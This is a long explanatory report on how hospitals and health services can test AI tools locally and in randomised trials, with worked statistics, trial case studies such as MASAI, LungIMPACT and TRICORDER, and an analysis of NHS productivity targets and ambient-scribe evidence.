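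Measured accuracy also depends on what researchers count as a prediction. Many studies use the highest score from each patient's stay, but a nurse sees one score at a time and has to decide what to do now. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports both measures for the second version. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. A buyer should ask the supplier which method it used.

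### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Even a careful local test can miss a bad label if the hospital checks the tool against that label. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

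The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm scored them as needing less help. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

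A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found the algorithm accurate for both groups. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of illness, such as poorly controlled disease. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which greatly reduced the bias in their tests. A buyer can look for the same fault by asking what a tool was trained to predict, then checking its scores against a more direct measure of what the buyer wants to know.

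### How to run a local test

A hospital considering a sepsis alert could follow the broad method that Dutta and colleagues used.

1. Write down the rules before seeing any results. The hospital decides what counts as a true case, which threshold it will use and what result would be good enough. It might require the alert to catch 60% of cases with no more than six alerts per true case. If it sets the rules afterwards, an enthusiastic team can usually find a threshold that makes the tool look good.

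2. Run the tool in silent mode until there are enough true cases. With 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month would need about six weeks to collect 100 cases if 7% of patients had sepsis, and five months if 2% did.

3. Check calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. Of 100 patients to whom a tool gives a 20% risk, about 20 should turn out to have the condition. Epic's scores are not percentages, and a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Staff need to know this before they see the number on a screen.

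4. Repeat the analysis for different groups, such as older patients, ethnic groups and each type of ward. Small groups give unreliable answers. With 10 cases, the margin of error on sensitivity is about 30 points either way, so the hospital may need to run the test for longer or combine its data with a neighbour's.

5. Count the alerts per true case and the work they would create. At Mass General Brigham's best-balanced threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, so staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find one case. The hospital should also count how many true cases its staff had already recognised when the alert appeared.

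6. Decide, using the rules from the first step. If the tool fails, the hospital can reject it or choose a new threshold, but it must test any new threshold on fresh patients.

Testing can start more cheaply with stored records. For software that reads scans, a few hundred past images with known diagnoses may be enough to reject a poor product. Stored records are less reliable for testing an alert, because staff often enter observations late, so a record may contain readings that weren't available when the alert would have fired.

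A test in silent mode can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts, and its results apply only to the version tested, so monitoring has to continue after purchase.

### What a test costs and who can run one

Most of the cost of a local test is staff time. Suppose an analyst costing £60,000 a year spends three months on the test, and two doctors each spend 25 hours checking records at £100 an hour. The total is £20,000, plus any fee the supplier charges for connecting the tool. That is modest compared with a contract worth hundreds of thousands of pounds, but hard to justify for a product that costs £10,000 a year.

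Large teaching hospitals can usually test accuracy claims on their own patients. Mass General Brigham had a shared records system, a central data store and researchers who had tested other commercial models. Yet Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without checking them, so having the means to run a test is evidently not enough to ensure that hospitals run one.

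Small hospitals also have the problem of seeing too few cases. The two smallest hospitals in Mass General Brigham's test together had 102 sepsis cases in more than five months, and only 19 under the strictest of the three definitions. Hospitals like these would do better to share a test with similar neighbours, using one set of rules and reporting each site's results separately. If twenty hospitals each ran the £20,000 test, they would spend £400,000 in total, but a shared analyst could do much of the work once.

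A GP practice or small council is unlikely to have an analyst, but it can still test simpler tools. If patients agree, two GPs could compare 50 drafts from an ambient scribe with the recordings and count the omissions and invented details. For a prediction tool, the practice could ask for results from organisations with similar patients, or buy through a regional body that has tested it.

### Results on simulated cases

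Suppliers may also offer accuracy figures from simulated cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in *Science*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

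An earlier paper on the same system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how researchers turned 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step exercises in which the doctor or AI system chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO does this by simulating a panel of experts who revise their theories as results arrive. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying AI models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. A buyer should therefore ask which model it will get and whether the supplier can change it.

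A gap of 47 percentage points is strong evidence that the system can gather information sensibly and solve cases that most generalists fail to solve. That could be valuable in a hospital with few specialists and justifies a serious trial. But as IT之家 points out, specialists or teams from several disciplines normally handle such cases, and the study did not include them. The generalists' 36% is therefore the wrong comparison for a hospital that refers difficult patients to specialists.

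Buyers also can't use the 83% figure to calculate positive predictive value. All 304 journal cases had a diagnosis to find, so they can't show how often the system would suggest a rare disease in someone with a minor illness. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, but they are simulations, and in practice patients can forget their symptoms and test results can arrive late. Because the journal cases are published, a buyer might also ask whether the underlying models were trained on any of them.

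EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The emergency records in the *Science* study came from the same hospital, so even an excellent result there would not show how the system performs on patients at a hospital in Leeds.

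## Trials of whether an AI tool improves care

Silent mode can show how accurate an alert is, but not whether patients do better when staff can see it. To find that out, researchers have to switch the alert on for some patients and not for others.

Researchers studying an AI tool that alerts ward staff usually begin with a small live test on one or two wards, watching how staff use the alert and what mistakes it causes. A larger trial then measures the effect. The researchers choose the main outcome in advance, and that choice limits what the trial can prove. They could measure how soon a doctor arrives, or how many patients die within 30 days. Deaths matter more, but they are rarer and depend on much besides the alert, so a trial that counts them needs far more patients.

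### Pilots without a fair comparison

Many pilots compare the six months after a tool arrives with the six months before. Hospitals tend to start where the problem looks worst, which alone can produce an apparent benefit through regression to the mean. Suppose 20 wards each average 10 emergency calls per half-year. By chance, the five wards with the most calls in any one half-year will average about 14. If the hospital installs an alert on those five, their average will probably drop back to about 10, a fall of nearly 30%, even if the alert has no effect.

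Wards that volunteer for a pilot often have a keen consultant and extra help from the supplier, which other wards won't get when the hospital extends the tool to them. Tracking other wards over the same months can reveal changes that would have happened anyway, but it can't make those wards comparable to the volunteers.

A trial of AI stethoscopes in British general practice shows how an unfair comparison can mislead. The device records heart sounds and a 15-second electrical trace, which algorithms check for heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). Euronews (2025) reported in September that patients examined with it were more than twice as likely to get a diagnosis of heart failure. But GPs chose whom to examine, and breathless patients are more likely both to be examined with the device and to have heart failure. The association held after statistical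 adjustment, though medical records don't include everything that makes a GP suspect heart failure.

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and 109 to continue as usual. Over 12 months, the practices with stethoscopes diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the device made no detectable difference to the diagnosis rate.

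Low use is the most likely reason. Clinicians did 12,725 examinations with the device in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so they used it on fewer than 2% of those patients. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use declined in some practices because the device added extra steps and didn't connect well with the records system. If the device doubled detection in 2% of patients, and those patients were at average risk, total diagnoses would rise by only 2%, too little for the trial to detect.

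The stethoscope may therefore work well when GPs use it. The trial analysed all patients in the group to which their practice was randomly assigned, whether or not anyone examined them with the stethoscope. This intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of supplying stethoscopes to practices, which is what a health board needs to know when considering whether to buy them for 100 practices.

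### Which design suits which tool

Randomising individual patients requires the fewest participants. It is suitable when using the tool for one patient does not affect the care of others, as with software that reads mammograms. This design works badly if clinicians learn from the tool, because a doctor who sees an AI's advice about one patient may later apply it to a control patient. Both groups then get similar care, and the trial underestimates the benefit. To avoid this, researchers randomise clinicians, wards or practices, which they call clusters, instead of individual patients.

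When software moves one patient's scan to the front of the queue, other patients wait longer, so people in the same queue can't serve as a fair comparison. Researchers can instead choose at random which days the software reorders the queue.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the tool, in random order. A hospital with 12 wards might introduce it in three wards every two months, so the last three wait eight months. Analysts compare wards that have the tool with wards still waiting in the same month, so they don't mistake the effects of a mild winter for a benefit of the tool. The design suits a hospital that has already decided to install the tool everywhere but can't do it all at once. However, the hospital will have paid for the tool in every ward by the end of the trial, whatever the result.

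*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial in American hospitals of software that reads brain scans after a stroke and notifies the team by phone. Among 243 patients, the software cut the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. Only two of the 31 heart and stroke trials in the review used this design, while 22 randomised individuals and five randomised clusters, all in parallel groups. A broader review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found only four cluster trials among 54.

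Most trials test whether a tool improves care. A tool meant to save labour may be worth buying if care gets no worse, and a non-inferiority trial tests that. The researchers first set a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The tool passes only if the confidence interval rules out a loss bigger than the margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small trial can miss a serious loss. In Ong and colleagues' review, a British trial of AI-assisted heart ultrasound in 2,213 patients did not show non-inferiority. The software may not have made referrals worse, but the trial could not rule out a loss bigger than the margin.

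### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 10% of patients on certain wards need an emergency transfer to intensive care, and a supplier expects its alert to cut this to 8%. Researchers normally want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there. The number of patients in each arm of the trial is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

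where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For 10% and 8%, n is about 3,200.

A trial that randomises whole clusters, such as wards, needs more patients than one that randomises patients individually. Patients on the same ward share nurses and routines, so their outcomes are somewhat alike and each extra patient adds less information. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity from 0 (none) to 1 (identical outcomes within each cluster). Researchers multiply n, the sample size for individual randomisation, by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients in each cluster. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the trial needs nearly twice as many patients.

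| Fall the trial should detect | Patients per arm, randomised singly | Patients per arm, in clusters of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 850 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 6,350 |
| 10% to 9% | 13,500 | 26,700 |

The trial in the middle row needs 127 wards in each arm, or 254 in total, which is about 13 hospital trusts with 20 wards each. Recruiting more patients per ward reduces the number of wards needed, but never below n × ρ per arm, which is about 64 here. So a single trust with 20 wards could not run this trial alone, however long it recruited.

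With so many wards, enough patients might arrive within a month or two. Getting approval, connecting the alert and training staff would take much longer, and some outcomes take years to appear. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It took that long partly because researchers had to count the cancers that appeared in the two years after screening.

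Large trials can cost little per patient if they use existing records. The stethoscope trial had a £1.2m award from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (O'Hare, *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*). That is less than 80p per registered patient, because the researchers took diagnoses from NHS records and didn't have to contact 1.5 million people. No single trust would spend £1.2m to test a tool that costs £100,000 a year, but if 100 trusts were each about to buy it, the trial would cost 12% of their combined first-year bill.

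### MASAI, the strongest case

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and to help them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

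| Measure | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the upper limit of 1.18 was just below the highest ratio they would have accepted, 1.20. A 20% rise from the control group's rate would have meant one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women.

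ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The trial doesn't establish that. Its interval covers anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and the difference between the groups comes to about 11 women, roughly 82 interval cancers against 93. What it does show is that radiologists can read much less without missing many more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts the reduction in their reading work at 44%, which is a valuable result for a screening service short of radiologists.

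Screening also detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, which is harder to interpret. The published rates imply about 338 detected cancers, compared with 262 in the control group. That is 76 more, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found later or never. Earlier treatment may save some of these women's lives, while others may have had surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. Longer follow-up would give a better estimate of how many women were helped or harmed.

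An NHS buyer can give the Swedish MASAI trial a lot of weight, but the NHS invites women for breast screening every three years, a longer gap than in Sweden, so a missed cancer has more time to grow.

### Faster X-ray reports without faster diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue speeds up the diagnosis of lung cancer (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). The trial ran at five NHS trusts and included 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested. The software read X-rays throughout the trial but reordered the queue only on randomly chosen days.

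The median time to a CT scan, the usual next test, was 53 days with or without reordering. Many of those scans were probably not urgent, but even among patients who had a CT within 14 days, the median was 8 days in both groups. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people, after a median of 44 days with reordering and 46 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cancer stage at diagnosis didn't differ significantly either.

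The software did what its maker intended. According to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, the time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But 13 hours is about 1% of 53 days, and nothing else on the way to a diagnosis got faster. Before buying, a hospital could check whether faster reports would help by timing each step its own patients go through. If they wait mostly for CT appointments, a faster X-ray report will do little for them.

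*Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing*, a 2024 conference report from AuntMinnieEurope, described a shorter wait for CT in the interim results, but the difference disappeared in the final analysis. A hospital that bought the software then would have paid for an improvement that the full results did not support.

The trial does not show whether AI helps radiologists find more cancers, because the AI's readings were available in both groups. The software and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in about a quarter of those cases. Testing whether finding these cases benefits patients would require a different trial in which some radiologists work without the software.

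### Language models in clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on an OpenAI language model. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. The tool checks an officer's notes as they are typed and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), written jointly with OpenAI staff, studied about 40,000 visits and reported fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with the tool.

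In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinical officers had the tool. They randomised 103 officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital care or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

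Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Neither difference was statistically significant. The estimate probably changed direction because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group.

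The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect of any tool. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. So a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest and worthwhile one is possible. Detecting modest changes in rare outcomes such as hospital admission and death would have required more than 100,000 patients.

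Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the AI group's notes more highly, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the copied text rather than better care. The trial found no difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever. Antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost 4 cents. However, the researchers calculated this after the trial and didn't count the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

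Staff response again seems to be a weak point. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the reviewers considered the officers' decisions about it unjustified in 72%. Buyers of a tool like this may need to put as much effort into how staff handle red alerts as into choosing the model.

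Researchers need fewer patients to measure the quality of decisions than to measure health outcomes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient and then revise it, if they wished, after feedback from a language model. On-site doctors compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Because each patient has both plans, differences between patients don't affect the comparison. But the doctors also treated those patients, so the study can't show whether the revised plans would have made anyone healthier.

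### How many tools have trial evidence

Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 trials through FDA records. In 28 of them, the main outcome was accuracy or another substitute for patients' health, and only 12 of the 34 had posted results. Reviews of the medical literature give a fuller picture because they can include trials that those records don't link to.

Ong and colleagues found 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease and stroke published by April 2026, with a median size of 455 patients. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit, but mostly on measures such as the time a scan took. Only three had a main outcome that the reviewers counted as a hard clinical endpoint, and all three were positive. In a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 hospital patients, AI that read heart tracings and alerted doctors to high-risk patients reduced the rate of death within 90 days by 17% (confidence interval 1%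 to 30%). In a Chinese trial of 21,603 patients, AI decision support after a stroke cut the rate of further strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease by 26%. The third trial tested AI guidance during a procedure for atrial fibrillation. Suppliers can therefore cite some good evidence that AI can improve health, but it usually comes from trials of other suppliers' products.

The reviewers judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias. Staff usually knew who had the AI, which can affect the care they give and how results are recorded. An earlier review by Lam's team, summarised in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, had similar results. Of its 39 trials across many diseases, 77% favoured the AI tool and about 20% had a low risk of bias. So many small positive trials give buyers reason to suspect that some negative ones were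 never published.

Two reporting guidelines help buyers check what a study tested. CONSORT-AI, introduced in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers who follow it report which version of the software they used, which input data they accepted or rejected, how staff used the output and what errors occurred. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the small live tests that come before a full trial. It puts more emphasis on who the users were, how they worked with the tool, any changes to the tool during the study and any harm.

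Researchers often leave out details listed in CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for trials of AI tools. In Ong and colleagues' review, the typical trial reported 57% of the items and none reported them all. The software version was one of the most common omissions, and without it a hospital can't tell whether the product on offer is the one tested. Following the guideline makes a trial's faults easier to see, though the trial may still be unsound.

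### When the software changes before the trial ends

Suppliers have a point when they object that the software tested in a trial will be out of date by the time the results appear. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, and almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final results. The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better and describe their result as a benchmark for its time.

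Some trials failed for reasons that better software would not have fixed. In LungIMPACT, patients were waiting for CT scans, and reading X-rays better would not have created more appointments. Many GPs with an AI stethoscope seldom used it. These findings will still be relevant after several software updates. Trials can also be quick when the outcome appears early and staff already use a shared records system, as in Kenya, where enrolment took 12 weeks.

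A platform trial can shorten the wait further, because researchers can add or drop treatments during the trial under one protocol, one set of approvals and one data system. The RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments began in British hospitals in March 2020 and by June had shown that a steroid saved lives. A group of trusts could run a platform trial of ward alerts, adding a competitor's product or a new version as another arm. Each arm would still need thousands of patients, so the method could keep up with yearly updates but not monthly ones.

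Randomised rollouts cost less than conventional trials. If a region can equip only half its clinics this year, it can draw lots to decide which half, then compare the two groups using routine records. Kelshiker and colleagues ran their stethoscope trial in much this way, within normal care. A hospital can also randomise an update, giving the new version to some wards while others keep the old one for a few months.

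Most updates to an AI tool don't need a new trial. NICE calls for a new evaluation when a product's purpose changes, and the FDA lets companies agree on some changes with it in advance, but hospitals can't tell from either approach when an old trial has stopped being relevant. Rules could require more evidence for larger changes.

| Change | Evidence before staff use it |
|---|---|
| A repair that should leave the results unchanged | The same outputs on a set of stored cases |
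| A retrained model with the same purpose | Old and new versions compared in silent mode on local patients |
| A different underlying language model | The same comparison, a clinician's review of sample outputs for new kinds of mistake, and a randomised rollout where practical |
| New users, a new function or the removal of a human check | A new trial |

Under these rules, a screening service could use MASAI to support a later version of Transpara that found at least as many cancers in the same stored mammograms as the trial version did. The service would need other evidence to let the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, even if the software hadn't changed, because at least one radiologist read every woman's scan in the trial.

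## Time savings and productivity targets

If a tool's only benefit is saving time, NICE's framework requires little evidence from the supplier that it does so. Yet the government expects much of the benefit of NHS technology to come from saved time. Because of national productivity targets, three products now have priority: a triage tool in the NHS App, Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, and ambient scribes. Scribes have by far the best evidence, including randomised trials that logged how long doctors spent on their notes.

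### How a productivity target shapes purchases

Productivity means how much care the NHS delivers with a given amount of staff time and other resources. At the 2025 spending review, the government said its funding would let the NHS raise productivity by 2% a year and save £17bn over three years, which would go back into patient care. At that rate, a hospital that now treats 100 patients would have to treat about 106 with the same resources after three years. The NHS Productivity Commission's *From diagnosis to delivery* describes the target as more than double the pre-pandemic growth rate. ITPro's *NHS set for huge tech investment boost in latest spending review* reports that the review also allowed up to £10bn for NHS technology by 2028–29.

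The government is relying on technology for much of this. About half the commitments in its 10 Year Health Plan, *Fit for the Future* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025), refer to technology or data. Digital Health's *DHSC and NHSE internal plan pledges £7.4bn digital investment* (2026) describes an unpublished delivery plan in which digital investment was expected to deliver 49% of the 10 Year Health Plan's productivity targets. If that means about half of the 2% target, then each year technology has to free nearly five more minutes of every eight-hour working day.

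A productivity target favours tools whose benefits are measured in time saved. The NHS values clinicians' time by multiplying the hours saved by the hourly cost of staff, so a supplier that promises to save three minutes per consultation gives a trust a figure it can use immediately. A supplier whose alert might prevent deaths needs a trial before it can offer a comparable figure.

National policy also narrows the choice of product. Planning guidance directs trusts to deploy scribes quickly, and NHS England favours scribes built into electronic records over standalone ones, according to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. In the Midlands, NHS England's regional team has picked a single supplier, Heidi (Robinson, 2026, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*). Integrated scribes save staff from copying text between systems,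 but the preference for them could lead a trust to choose one over a standalone product with better results.

The pressure is unlikely to ease. In the budget of 28 October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI as part of a "digital overhaul" of government meant to reduce spending (Pye, 2026, *Budget 2026*).

### Where the £41bn comes from

In July 2026, NHS England set out how it would spend the £10bn over three years. Its announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, predicted £41bn in total benefits over the next decade. *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS's technology* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the official basis for that number, raised the estimate to £43bn by March 2036 and divided it among seven programmes.

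| Programme | Estimated benefit | Confidence in individual benefits | Examples of what it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming People-Facing Services | £15.9bn | 20% to 95% | NHS App, triage, online booking |
| Frontline Productivity | £15.3bn | 2% to 30% | Ambient scribes, faster systems, medicines management |
| Transforming and Connecting Care | £5.7bn | 5% to 70% | A single record for each patient |
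| Core Infrastructure | £4.8bn, awaiting final approval | 30% to 90% | Microsoft services, process automation |
| Federated Data Platform | £782m, to 2030–31 | 20% to 70% | An existing platform for NHS data |
| Establishing Operational Excellence | £739m | 10% to 90% | Better data flows, AI to manage patient flow |
| Cyber Improvement | £135m | 60% | National cyber security |

According to the BMJ editorial on the programme, much of the gain should come from app triage and scribes. These tools belong to the two largest programmes, which together are worth £31.2bn and contain 107 separate benefits, such as shorter waits for slow computers and fewer missed appointments. The published breakdown doesn't give a figure for either tool, so nobody outside government can check how much of the £43bn depends on them.

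The estimates start with business cases that follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. Assessors and workshops put a value on each benefit, and analysts then reduce it by a confidence percentage. At 10% confidence, a benefit valued at £100m would apparently count as £10m. None of the 36 benefits in Frontline Productivity has a confidence above 30%, so their total before these reductions must have been at least £51bn.

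Reductions on this scale make the estimate more cautious than the headline suggests, but also heavily dependent on judgement. If assessors raised their confidence in a scribe from 10% to 20%, the predicted benefit would double without any new data on consultation times. The publication containing these figures acknowledges that the evidence is weaker for ambient scribes and AI triage than for other investments, but adds that "patients expect us to be adopting these technologies at speed".

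Much of the £43bn is not money the NHS could spend elsewhere. Most of the benefit in Frontline Productivity is staff time, and the analysts currently treat all of its productivity savings as "non-cash releasing". The NHS gains from the freed time only if staff use it for something worthwhile.

The July announcement also said that the improvements would deliver around half of the 10 Year Health Plan's commitments. A footnote to the August figures shows that this is the share of commitments that refer to technology, digital or data systems. The figure does not measure how likely the technology is to fulfil them.

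### App triage and Copilot

The evidence cited for the triage tool comes from one GP practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites. The tool asks about a patient's problem, adapts its questions to the answers, and either directs the patient to a service or passes the information to clinicians. NHS England reports that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while patient satisfaction held steady.

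A shorter queue is an improvement, but a simpler online form might also have achieved it. A shorter queue also doesn't show whether the tool sent people to the right place. If the tool directs 100 patients to a pharmacy, a buyer needs to know how many turned out to need a GP or an emergency department. NHS England plans to reach more than 200,000 patients with the tool in the next year and every app user by April 2028. According to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, the 2028 date comes from the 10 Year Health Plan, so the deadline was set before those 200,000 patients had used the tool. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* reports that health leaders consider the evidence on productivity thin.

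NHS England is giving Copilot, which drafts documents and helps staff analyse data, to 505,000 staff after a pilot with 30,000, according to *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools* (Hale, 2026). The July announcement said that workers in the pilot had cut their time on administration by an average of two days a month, but it did not explain how this was measured or mention a comparison group.

Two days a month is about 10% of a full-time job. If all 505,000 staff saved that much time, the NHS would gain about a million working days a month, equivalent to hiring about 50,000 full-time staff. A gain that large should be visible in overtime bills or the number of letters each team sends. NHS England could test for it by randomising the order in which departments get their licences.

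### The American approach

The US federal government runs few hospitals outside the military and veterans' systems, so it influences purchases mostly through research money, payment and regulation. In June 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health chose teams for ADVOCATE, a three-year programme that will try to build the first FDA-authorised AI agent able to provide specialist heart care around the clock on its own. Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, writes that the programme's deeper purpose is to make the FDA define a lasting route to authorisation for such products.

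The federal government also wants more investment in health AI, which is partly why it is ending the model card requirement. But an ADVOCATE product must satisfy the FDA before reaching its goal, while English trusts can buy scribes from a registry that relies on self-certification.

### What randomised trials of scribes found

The main randomised trials of ambient scribes took place in American outpatient clinics. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial lasted two months, and the records system logged the time doctors spent on each note.

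Doctors using Nabla, an AI scribe, cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Doctors in the control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The scribe therefore saved about 23 seconds per note, and a pilot without a control group would have overstated the saving as 41 seconds. Relative to the control group, note time fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX reduction could easily be due to chance.

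Low use lowered the average savings, because the analysis counted all the doctors' notes even though they used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla's whole effect came from the visits in which doctors used it, it saved an average of about 78 seconds in each of those visits. A trust considering Nabla could reasonably hope to save between 23 and 78 seconds per visit, depending on how often its staff use it.

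A trial at the University of Wisconsin had heavier users and found a larger saving. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all volunteers, received a scribe called Abridge in three waves, in random order. The typical participant used it for about 71% of notes. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day (15 to 26 minutes), excluding the most extreme 0.5% of observations, which the researchers attributed to how they converted the logs to a standard day. After a similar correction, work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

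In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers at Duke University try two scribes in random order. One product saved about three more minutes a day than the other, and clinicians liked it better, so the choice of product matters. Evening work was largely unchanged. The trial had no group without a scribe, so it can't show how much time either product saved compared with ordinary note-taking.

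The largest study of scribes, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems and compared changes among the 1,809 who received a scribe with changes among their colleagues over the same months. The scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes on notes and 13 fewer minutes in the records system as a whole per eight hours of scheduled appointments. Clinicians with a scribe also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. At four of the five sites, they had chosen to have the scribe, so they may have expected to benefit from it.

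These results suggest that scribes save roughly 15 to 20 minutes a day for outpatient clinicians who want one and use it regularly. A meta-analysis from August 2026, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, is less conclusive. Its pooled estimate favours scribes, but the interval runs from a large saving to a moderate loss of time, and the reviewers rate the certainty as low.

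### Burnout and errors

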